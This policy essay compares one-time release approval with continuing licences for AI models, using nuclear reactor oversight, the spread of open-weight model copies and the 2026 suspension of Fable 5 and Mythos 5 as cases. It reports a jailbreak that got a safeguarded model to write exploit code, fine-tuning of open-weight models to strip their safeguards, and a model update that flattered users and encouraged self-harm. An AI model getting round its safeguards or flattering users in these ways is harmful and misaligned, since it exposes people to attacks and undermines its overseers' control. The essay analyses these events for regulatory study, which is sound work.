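# One-time release permission versus continuing licence oversight for AI models that cannot be recalled

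## What a licence controls, and why published weights escape it

Under a one-time release permission, a government authority approves or refuses the publication of a powerful AI model beforehand and cannot recall the model afterwards. Under a continuing licence, a company may run its model only while it meets certain conditions, and the authority can inspect the company, change the conditions, or suspend or revoke the licence. Nuclear power plants run under continuing licences, and AI models could too, as long as they stay on computers that their developers control. Once a developer has published a model's files for anyone to download, most of the controls in a continuing licence stop working, and the authority cannot undo its earlier decision.

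### What a licence is made of

A licence is an official permission for a person or company, the licensee, to do something that the law otherwise forbids. It comes with conditions, such as a limit on a lorry driver's hours or a staffing rule for a reactor's control room. A licensee that breaches them can be fined or have the licence suspended or revoked.

All of this rests on the rarely stated assumption that the licensee is the one carrying out the licensed activity. When a regulator revokes a bus company's licence, it only has to order one company to stop. The company can obey because it controls the buses, and if it keeps running them, the public can see that it has disobeyed.

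Revoking some permissions can't undo what they allowed. A city that lets an owner demolish a house can fine the owner for the dust, but it can't get the house back if a historian objects a week later. A permit to release a foreign beetle to control a weed is closer to the AI case, because the beetles breed and spread. If the ministry revokes the permit a year later, the permit-holder stops releasing beetles, but the ones already in the fields keep breeding. A regulator can also attach conditions to a one-time permission and punish an applicant who lied to get it, but these powers don't give it control over the beetles already released.

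### Weights, and who has the file

An AI model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a typed question, into an output. The NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, describes weights as the values a model has learned from its training examples. Training a leading model is slow and expensive, but the resulting weights are stored in an ordinary computer file. Anyone with that file and a suitable machine can run, copy and alter the model.

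Developers of hosted models keep that file on servers they control. Users send questions through a website or a programming interface and get answers back without touching the weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists what the developer can still do after launch: update the safety filters, cut off a user, watch for patterns of misuse, or shut the whole system down. A continuing licence would order the developer to use these powers, which do work in practice. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes the April 2025 update of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. No regulator had to step in, but one could have ordered the same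 reversal.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. People often call such models "open source", which overstates what is released. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which included the recipe for its training data required by the formal definition of open source. The missing recipe makes little difference to a regulator, since nobody needs it to run or change the model.

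Some arrangements fall between open and closed release, such as giving the weights to a few vetted researchers, and Zhang concedes that a simple split between the two is reductive. Zhang still draws the critical line where the public can download the weights, and that seems right for licensing.

Some developers now publish the weights of large and capable models. In November 2026, the *People's Daily* reported that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had published the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest open model in the world by number of weights (谷, 2026, *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次*). The best open models now match the scores of the best closed ones after two to five months on some tests, according to the Chinese news report *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (凤凰网, 2026). An ability that a regulator supervises in a hosted model this spring may therefore be available in a downloadable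 one by autumn.

Open-weight models also come with licences, but these are copyright licences, which set a developer's terms for people who use its work and are unrelated to permission from a state. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b*, for instance, comes under Apache 2.0, according to the model's page. Apache 2.0 is a standard software licence whose copyright grant is perpetual and irrevocable. Other developers write stricter terms but have trouble enforcing them against people they can't see. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes even though Meta's terms prohibited it.

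### What happens after publication

OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and its spread is unusually easy to follow.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted 429,000 downloads of OpenAI's release in its first seven days on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. The total reached 2.7 million after 30 days, 10.3 million after 90 and 21.5 million after 180. By 23 May 2026 it was 37.8 million. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 4 September 2026, was downloaded about as quickly at first, with 410,100 downloads after about a week, according to Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open models.

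Lambert and Brand count any request to the site's file server as a download, so bots and automated software tests inflate the figures. But a company that downloads the model once and serves it to its whole staff from its own machines counts as only one download. The 37.8 million total is therefore not a count of users or copies, and nobody knows the real number of either. This uncertainty hardly matters for a recall, meaning an end to the use of a model that is already out. One surviving copy is enough to start the spread again, and an authority that needed a month to spot a problem and order the files removed would have faced 2.7 million recorded downloads.

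Other people and companies also host copies of the model. The files on OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* page at Hugging Face total 196 GB, apparently because OpenAI supplies the weights in three formats. Another account's upload, the-qa-company's *gpt-oss-120b*, is 65.3 GB, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Red Hat AI's *gpt-oss-120b* is a copy under a software company's account, and NVIDIA's *gpt-oss-120b* page offers the model from the chipmaker's own catalogue, under NVIDIA's own terms. 66ton99's *gpt-oss-120b* repackages files that LM Studio, which makes software for running models on personal computers, had already converted. It had only 479 downloads in a month, but it and all the other copies would survive if OpenAI deleted its own page.

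Hosting sites can remove the copies they host, but not those stored elsewhere. The NTIA notes that the French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, where users send pieces of a file directly to one another and no single party controls the distribution.

Altered versions of the weights also circulate, many with harmless and useful changes. For example, Unsloth's *gpt-oss-120b-GGUF* is a 1.01 TB set of compressed versions that store the weights as less precise numbers so that the model fits on smaller machines. People download such versions quickly. In the week after launch, OpenAI's own files for the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, had 2.0 million downloads, according to Hugging Face figures, and three repackaged versions from LM Studio and Unsloth had almost 1.5 million combined.

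Fine-tuning changes a model more deeply. It means training the finished model a little further on new examples, such as texts in a language the developer neglected or examples that teach the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The NTIA points out that this takes far less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. In their view, no safeguard survives enough fine-tuning on enough data, so a developer can at most make the job tedious. Filters that sit outside the model and check its inputs and outputs are even easier to remove, because the user can simply leave them off.

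The best counts of how many altered versions can follow a release are for Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. Constellation Research, quoting Hugging Face's August 2026 survey, gives 151,448 derivatives on that site, with roughly 180 to 210 added each day. 凤凰网 reported more than 170,000 by the start of December, which is consistent with that rate. Alibaba's own August figure, reported in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026), was more than 300,000, so the two tallies evidently count different things. On either count, no inspectorate could examine every version. A regulator's conditions on how a model must behave applied to the file it approved, which is now only one of many versions.

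Developers and authorities can't see most of what people do with published weights. OpenAI advertises that gpt-oss-120b fits on a single H100, a data-centre chip that a small firm can buy or rent. A user can download the file, disconnect the machine from the internet and run the model for years without OpenAI or any authority learning what for. Hospitals and banks like open-weight models because they can use them without sending patients' or customers' data to anyone. But few people could run a very large model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro at home, and the NTIA expects big, heavily used models to run mostly in commercial data centres, which officials can at least visit.

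### Undoing a harm and withdrawing a permission

Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models "come with no undo button." The phrase combines two questions that a regulator has to keep apart: whether anybody can undo a harm, and whether anybody can withdraw the permission that made the harm possible.

A serious reactor accident can make a district uninhabitable for decades, and no fine or revocation can undo that. But the state can withdraw permission to run the reactor at any time before an accident, and much of the value of a continuing licence lies in that power. If inspectors find cracks in a pressure vessel, for example, the regulator can order a shutdown and prevent the accident. The fuel still needs cooling and guarding, but the dangerous activity stops once one company, at a known address, obeys one order.

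With published weights, the harm can sometimes be undone even though the permission cannot be effectively withdrawn. Suppose an open-weight model turns out to give bad tax advice. People who file wrong returns can correct them, which ends the harm. But if a regulator revoked the developer's permission, the developer could comply in full by deleting the model's page and dismissing the team, and the model would still give bad tax advice on every machine that has a copy. The order applies to the licensee, but the model is now run by thousands of other people who never held a licence that could be revoked. A parliament could forbid everyone to possess the file, but that would be a prohibition on the general public, with the policing that requires, rather than the withdrawal of a permission.

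A hosted model is like the reactor in this respect. Someone might use one to help plan an attack that kills people, and nobody could undo those deaths. But the developer could still cut off the attacker's access the same afternoon, and the regulator could order the developer to remove the capability the attacker used for everyone else.

This matters most after the first serious accident. Under a continuing licence, a bad accident at one plant is a reason to inspect or close its sister plants, so the first disaster can help to prevent a second. After a one-time permission, the regulator may learn just as much but cannot apply the lesson to the model it has already approved. It can only be stricter with the next applicant. The argument for relying entirely on a decision before release is therefore that the permission cannot be taken back, and this argument gets stronger as the possible harms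 get worse. Irreversible harm is not enough of a reason by itself, since many dangerous industries manage such harms through inspection.

Weights can also escape a licence without the developer choosing to publish them. A stolen copy of a hosted model's weights is as impossible to recall as a published one. The NTIA cites a March 2023 press report that a powerful Meta language model had leaked online. Theft may leave a regulator less informed than publication would, because a thief who keeps the file private gives no sign of who is using it or how they have changed it. A continuing licence for a hosted model is therefore about as reliable as the security protecting its weights. Zhang counts protection of the weights against theft among the safeguards developers can strengthen. For a regulator, it is more like a precondition, since every other licence condition lapses in practice for a stolen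 copy.

Three things decide how the two forms of licence compare. The first is the harm an error can do. An authority may permit a release that does more harm than good, or block or delay one that would have done more good than harm, and under a one-time permission it can correct only the refusal. The second is how much evidence the authority needs before release, since an inspector who can return next year needs to know less today than an official who decides only once. The third is leverage after release, meaning what a regulator can still do, and to whom, once the weights are on machines it will never inspect.

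## How a nuclear operating licence keeps working after it is granted

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is an independent federal agency that licenses every commercial power reactor. A reactor's first operating licence runs for 40 years. The NRC continues to oversee the plant throughout that time, and can inspect it, question its owner, order changes or shut it down.

### The powers, from first licence to renewal

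Every operating licence carries the standard terms in the NRC's *§ 50.54 Conditions of licenses*. A licensed operator must be at the controls whenever the reactor runs. The owner must keep emergency plans in force, arrange cover for the cost of cleaning up after an accident, and get the NRC's written consent before transferring the licence. The owner also accepts from the start that the licence will be subject to any later laws, rules and orders.

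Once the plant is running, the NRC keeps at least two resident inspectors there, and specialists visit from its regional offices. In early 2026 routine inspections took about 2,012 hours a year at a typical site with two reactors (King 2026, *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, a paper by the NRC's executive director). That is roughly one full-time employee's hours. The plant's own staff see far more. They typically write several thousand reports a year on conditions that need attention (GAO 2004, *Nuclear Regulation*, a report by Congress's auditors). The inspectors concentrate on the equipment that matters most for safety. For much of the rest they rely on the owner, who must by law give the NRC complete and accurate information.

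Under paragraph (f) of § 50.54, the NRC can demand written statements under oath from a plant's owner at any time before the licence expires, to help it decide whether to change, suspend or revoke the licence. It must show that the possible safety problem justifies the work it is asking for, unless it is only checking that the plant follows rules that already apply. This power partly makes up for the shortage of inspectors, because the NRC can make the owner account for parts of the plant that its inspectors haven't checked.

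The next step is an order to change, suspend or revoke the licence. *§ 2.202 Orders*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (the eCFR), sets out the procedure. An order must allege either a violation or "potentially hazardous conditions", so the NRC can act against an owner who has done nothing wrong. The owner has 20 days to answer under oath and can demand a hearing. The NRC can make the order take effect at once if public health or safety requires it or if the violation was wilful. An owner who thinks an immediate order rests on mere suspicion can challenge it before a presiding officer, but the officer may not put the order on hold while deciding. Even if the officer rules for the owner, the order stays in force until the Commission acts on that ruling, so a reactor ordered to shut down immediately stays off during the dispute.

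The NRC's *§ 50.100 Revocation, suspension, modification of licenses, permits, and approvals for cause* sets out the grounds for the most drastic orders. Most concern misconduct by the company, namely making a material false statement, failing to build or run the plant as its licence requires, or breaking a rule or an order. But with a few exceptions, the NRC may also revoke a licence because of conditions that would have justified refusing the original application, even if the company is not at fault. Those conditions can come to light through a report, a record, an inspection or "other means".

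Suppose the NRC licensed a plant in 1975 believing that a nearby geological fault was inactive, and in 2005 geologists showed that it was active. Nobody lied in 1975, and the owner has followed every rule since, but the NRC would have refused the licence if it had known the fault was active. Under § 50.100, it can treat the new evidence much as if it were still deciding on the application. The first approval is therefore always provisional, and the NRC can grant it with some questions still open because it can act on answers that arrive 30 years later.

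The NRC rarely orders an operating plant to shut down. GAO found that the agency issued only one such enforcement order in its first 28 years, in 1987, after discovering control-room staff asleep on duty at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. The power can still matter, because owners know the NRC has it and may agree to shut down before an order arrives.

When a licence nears its end, the NRC can extend it by up to 20 years, and can do so more than once. Under the eCFR's *Requirements for Renewal of Operating Licenses for Nuclear Power Plants*, the owner must show how it will manage the ageing of long-lived parts such as the reactor vessel, the pipes and the electrical cables. If the review gives reason to doubt that the plant is safe today, the owner must address the problem under the existing licence, and the NRC leaves it out of the renewal decision. Such a narrow review makes sense only because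 the NRC can use its other powers to reopen a question at any time.

### Corrosion at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse is a reactor on Lake Erie, about 20 miles from Toledo, Ohio. In 2002 it was run by a subsidiary of the power company FirstEnergy. The reactor core sits in a steel vessel under a bolted lid about six inches thick, called the vessel head. Tubes called nozzles pass through the head. The cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but can eat away carbon steel quickly if it leaks and stays liquid.

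In 1993 the industry had already considered whether leaking nozzles might badly corrode a vessel head, and concluded that somebody would notice the leak before that happened. The NRC agreed, according to its brochure *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*.

An NRC inspection team later found evidence that the corrosion at Davis-Besse had been present at least as early as 1998, NEI Magazine reported. NRC inspectors knew at the time about boric acid deposits on the reactor vessel head and air monitors clogged with boric acid, and in 2000 the resident inspector saw evidence of rust on the head. GAO found that the inspectors didn't understand what these signs could mean and didn't fully pass them on. The NRC also rated FirstEnergy a good performer in those years, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions.

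In the spring of 2001, inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks around several nozzles. In response, the NRC sent a bulletin in August to the owners of similar reactors. Owners of the most susceptible reactors had to say how they would inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait. Only two of these reactors, including Davis-Besse, had no plan to meet that date.

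A thorough inspection required shutting down the plant, and FirstEnergy wanted to wait for a refuelling stop at the end of March 2002. It sent the NRC five letters arguing that its past inspections were good enough, according to the Justice Department's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006). The NRC drafted an order that would have shut the plant down by December, but then compromised on a mid-February shutdown. GAO sharply criticised the NRC for making this decision without guidance on when to shut a plant, relying instead on guidance meant for licence changes. GAO also found that the NRC's risk estimate was too low, and that even this estimate was above the level the agency generally accepts.

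After the shutdown, workers removed about 900 pounds of boric acid from the head and found three cracked nozzles. In early March they found a hole the size of a pineapple, where the acid had eaten through the carbon steel and left only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick. The lining, which was not designed to hold the pressure, had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking. If it had burst, cooling water would have escaped from the vessel. If the back-up systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted.

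The NRC was firm from then on. In a letter of 13 March 2002, it required the company to get its approval before restarting the reactor, and it repeated that condition in May (NRC, 2002). It didn't give approval until March 2004. In those two years FirstEnergy spent about $605 million on a new head, other modifications and replacement power, according to the Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006). The NRC also fined the company $5.45 million, the largest fine in the agency's history. In January 2006 the company agreed to pay a further $28 million to avoid prosecution, and admitted the government could prove that its employees had knowingly misled the NRC.

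The shutdown and repairs cost $605 million, about 18 times as much as both penalties together. That figure roughly indicates the plant's reversal cost, the cost of undoing an approved activity, although part of it paid for repairs and improvements. The cost was large but finite, and FirstEnergy had a working reactor afterwards.

Continuing oversight found the hole before it caused an accident. FirstEnergy's inspections in 1996, 1998 and 2000 did not lead to its discovery. It was found during an inspection that the NRC had requested because of cracks elsewhere. But the corrosion could have been found about four years earlier, and the reactor had been allowed to run six weeks past the NRC's own deadline.

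An NRC task force concluded that the damage was preventable and blamed the agency, the owner and the industry, according to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*. The NRC (2006) later emphasized FirstEnergy's failure to give it complete information. Any regulator that depends on an operator's reports is exposed to that kind of failure, but it can't fully explain what happened here, because the NRC's own inspector had seen evidence of the rust.

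The NRC used what it had learned to require more thorough examinations of vessel heads at other plants, where the results were much better, according to NEI Magazine. The task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers accepted all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. In 2004, GAO criticized the NRC for still having no plan to write specific guidance for shutdown decisions. The NRC replied that its existing guidance was sufficient.

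### The backfit rule

Companies find it hard to invest in nuclear plants when the NRC can always ask for more, because new demands may come after they have already spent a fortune on construction. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, owners of half-built plants had to meet stricter safety standards, and a few of them went broke, according to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*. The best-known failure was the Washington Public Power Supply System, which gave up on three unfinished plants in 1983. Workers there had to reinstall one section of piping 17 times, and the project's cost reached $24 billion. New safety demands weren't the only reason for such overruns, and *Forbes* blamed the industry's managers.

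The NRC has limited its own power to impose "backfits", which are required changes to the design, equipment or operating procedures of a plant that already has a licence. *Union of Concerned Scientists v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (D.C. Circuit, 1987) explains the term. Under the backfit rule, 10 CFR 50.109, the NRC must normally carry out a documented analysis before it imposes such a change. The analysis must show a substantial increase in the overall protection of the public (eCFR), and the NRC must also find that the increase justifies the cost (NRC guidelines, 1990).

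Changes that bring a plant into line with existing requirements, or that are necessary for what the law calls adequate protection, don't have to pass the cost test, but the NRC has to document its reasons for them. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, challenged the 1985 version of the rule, and the appeals court struck it down for improperly letting the NRC consider costs, according to the law reporter ELR's summary of *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987). The same court upheld a clearer version two years later.

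If a new kind of pump would make an already safe plant slightly safer for $50 million, the NRC probably couldn't order the owner to install it. But if inspectors found a hole in the vessel head, the NRC could order the repair whatever it cost. The rule therefore protects owners against gradually rising standards, but not against the discovery that their plant is dangerous. This protection makes it less risky for them to build a plant. In return, the public accepts that an old plant may lawfully be somewhat less safe than a new one.

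A rule like this also has to bind the regulator's staff who write to plant owners. In the mid-1980s, GAO noted that the NRC had struggled to get its staff to recognise new demands as backfits and send them for review. An owner can face a long series of modest requests that the officials making them don't think of as new requirements.

### Faster licensing and fewer inspections

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, published in the Federal Register as *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). The order accuses the NRC of guarding against the most remote risks while ignoring the harm this caution does to the country. It also states that only two of the reactors the agency has authorised since 1978 have entered commercial operation. The complaint is that the NRC wrongly refused reactors that would have been worth building.

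The order gave the NRC 18 months to decide any application to build and run a new reactor, and a year to decide any application to keep an existing one running. It also called for strict limits on the design changes the NRC can demand once construction has begun, a lighter inspection programme, and longer renewals where the evidence supports them. The NRC was to finish rewriting its rules by 23 November 2026.

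Several rules that speed up the first decision are now final. One, effective May 2026, loosened the procedure for the hearings that the NRC must hold before it grants certain licences (NRC, *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process*, 2026). Another lets applicants reuse safety evidence from reactors tested under the Energy and War Departments (gHale, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*, October 2026), but the NRC still evaluates the commercial design independently. In November the agency narrowed the work of its independent committee of safety experts to new or safety-significant questions (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026).

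The biggest package, more than 550 pages long, was still a proposal in early December 2026. It would lengthen each licence renewal from 20 years to 40 (*Nuclear News*, *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*, 2026). It would also set new thresholds for design changes that the NRC initiates, and let owners who meet certain conditions change some of their safety methods without NRC review. In July the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which tracks the rules, listed the final version for 29 December, after the order's deadline.

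On 25 March 2026 the Commission approved a plan that, together with earlier changes, cuts routine inspection hours by 38%. Security inspections lose about half their resources, according to *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), an account by the law firm Morgan Lewis. Engineering inspections drop from the equivalent of 280 hours a year to 175 hours every three years, or about 58 a year. The staff had proposed 175 hours every year. The two resident inspectors stay, and owners must still correct every violation, though inspectors will write up fewer of the minor ones.

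King justifies the cuts by arguing that plants have become safer. The number of events each year that could have led to a serious accident has fallen by about 60% since 2000. Emergency reactor shutdowns are down by roughly half from the early 2000s, despite a slight recent rise. NRC findings above the lowest level of significance have fallen by about 70% since 2015, although King concedes that some of this decline reflects changed thresholds for security findings. The first two measures are more convincing, because an emergency shutdown happens whether or not an inspector is watching. They are good evidence about the fleet as a whole, but weaker evidence about whether something is going wrong unnoticed at a single plant. Davis-Besse, for example, had a good rating while its vessel head was corroding.

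More inspection hours alone might not have prevented the damage to the vessel head, since the inspectors there saw the warning signs and misread them. The Commission has ordered refresher training for regional inspectors, which addresses that problem more directly. The cut to inspections of how well each plant finds and fixes its own faults looks harder to defend. A team of four had carried out these inspections every two years, and they had produced more findings than any other type. A team of two will now do them every three years. FirstEnergy's failure to trace the source of the boric acid was the kind of failure these inspections examine.

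None of these changes removes the NRC's legal powers. Licences for new types of reactor stay open to amendment by later rules and orders, under the eCFR's *§ 53.1502 Specific terms and conditions of licenses*, and the NRC can still demand sworn answers or shut a plant down. It can also restore the inspections, because the Commission's decision in *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026) lets the staff readjust the programme if safety performance declines significantly. But the same document describes the agency's focus as shifting "from oversight to licensing". The NRC is shortening its licensing reviews and reducing later inspections at the same time, so it relies more on what owners choose to tell it.

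### What the powers depend on

The NRC's powers would achieve little without four ordinary facts about a nuclear plant:

- The plant stays on a fixed site. Inspectors can work there every day, and the owner can't move the reactor out of reach when they find something.
- It has an identifiable operator, with managers and money that an order or a fine can reach.
- It produces a steady flow of operating data, from instruments, repair records and the inspectors' own visits. The Davis-Besse case shows how badly the NRC can go wrong when this information is false or nobody understands it.
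- It can be shut down, like a hosted AI model, and it then stays off until the NRC agrees to a restart.

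## Continuing oversight of AI models that stay on the developer's servers

Hosted AI models largely share the four features that let the NRC oversee a reactor. They run in large data centres, which nobody can move quickly. Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models, offers them on its own platform and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so an inspector would have several sites to visit, but not many. The company is easy to find and has a lot to lose. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that investors valued it at $965 billion in May 2026. The developer can record what people do with the model, because every question and answer passes through computers it owns or rents, and it can switch the model off.

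The comparison with reactors is imperfect because a reactor's design changes slowly, while a developer can replace a model or its filters in an afternoon. The system an inspector examined may not be the one running a few days later. Developers also know little about who their users are. This became important in June 2026, when the US government first used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

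### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable 5 went to the general public with much stronger safeguards. The most important were classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look like hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous.

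Anthropic worked with the government to test Fable 5 before the launch and received approval to deploy it, a person close to the company told Reuters (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). If that account is right, the approval lasted three days.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees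 in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to obey, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm whose lawyers represented a customer that sued over the order. The company could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone the same day. Its older models kept running.

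Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, but he didn't explain in the letter why the restrictions were necessary. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, summarises a fuller public account by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that Anthropic had refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He described the order as a reluctant last resort against a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

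Anthropic replied within hours, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It called the jailbreak narrow and the vulnerabilities minor and already known. It said that other public models could find them without any jailbreak, and that no tester had yet found a "universal" jailbreak that opened up a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet block every narrow jailbreak, so applying the same standard to everyone would halt new releases across the industry. It still agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments if it used a transparent and fair process set out in law. Two days later, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

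Anthropic's best evidence came from tests it reported at the end of the month. Every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. If so, this jailbreak added almost no marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what other models and tools already posed. But the company ran these tests itself, and they covered only one jailbreak. Officials could reasonably have worried about what the next one would allow, because Fable 5 was Mythos 5 with filters on.

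### What changed before the government relented

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed the company to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The exemption covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, therefore came back first, to users the government had approved by name. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

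Two things had visibly changed in those 18 days. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding, which then went automatically to a weaker model. Anthropic had also made promises, three of which Lutnick listed: to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. The company's own, longer list included a promise to give government testers early access to models that push the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with Anthropic engineers to help them.

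The new classifier probably wasn't the main reason for the reversal. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined both the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, it found both extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the emergency order was needed, unless CAISI reached its view of the old safeguards only after the order was issued.

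Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of another part of the department, CAISI. He also confirmed that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order, and said they didn't need to.

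The promises look more important. Lutnick announced that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*. A licensing authority would use similar language, although an executive order of 2 June had expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing of AI models. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the order's voluntary review. Some press accounts instead credit industry criticism and the fear of falling behind foreign rivals. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026) rightly treats these explanations as guesses.

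### Is access to a hosted model an export?

The United States had no licensing law for AI models, so Lutnick used export law. He relied on an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells a company that it needs a licence for certain future exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. The Anthropic letter was broader and covered every foreign national.

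The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identifies two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation against diverting goods to military intelligence users in a short list of countries. Even if both applied to Claude, the Commerce Department still had to show that letting someone use it counted as an export.

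US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". But a release normally means revealing the technology itself, for instance by handing over a program's source code. A person who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer and never sees the weights. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, says that calling this a release is "a considerable stretch". BIS itself had concluded in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked the power to control it.

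The government had two possible replies. The first is that enough access to a model might amount to handing over the technology, because a rival can send the model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The Harvard essay compares this to ordinary software. The rules on deemed exports leave out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a patient engineer can work back from it to something like the source code. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make giving access to a model one.

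The second reply is that the answers themselves may count as technology under export rules, which define it as information necessary to develop or use controlled items. Rozenshtein points out that this arguably covers an AI model's instructions for a cyberattack. This seems the better argument, since the user does receive the answer. But it would justify blocking only dangerous answers, and Lutnick had also blocked harmless ones, such as recipes and homework help. To defend that, the department would have had to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't separate the two, which the company disputed.

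No court settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case after access returned. In November BIS issued a rule on remote access, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), but it covers access to computing power. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that do a lot of work for companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries. The rule also removed the export category for model weights, which the government had never enforced. Rozenshtein thinks weights fit export law best, but users of a hosted model never receive them.

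### The costs of an unpredictable stop

Mechanically, the power worked very well. Within hours, one letter stopped a model that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If the order was a mistake, the government could correct it in 18 days, whereas the Davis-Besse nuclear plant took two years to restart. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, Amazon's report would have come too late for any order to have an effect, and every user could have run the model without the improved classifier.

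The government used this power without published standards, which harmed customers and allies. Customers lost a product they had built on, with no warning and nobody to appeal to. Allied countries lost a tool for defending their networks, and European officials complained to Semafor about depending on decisions made in Washington. The law firm Spencer Fane now advises companies to cover government-ordered shutdowns in their AI contracts and to have a second model ready.

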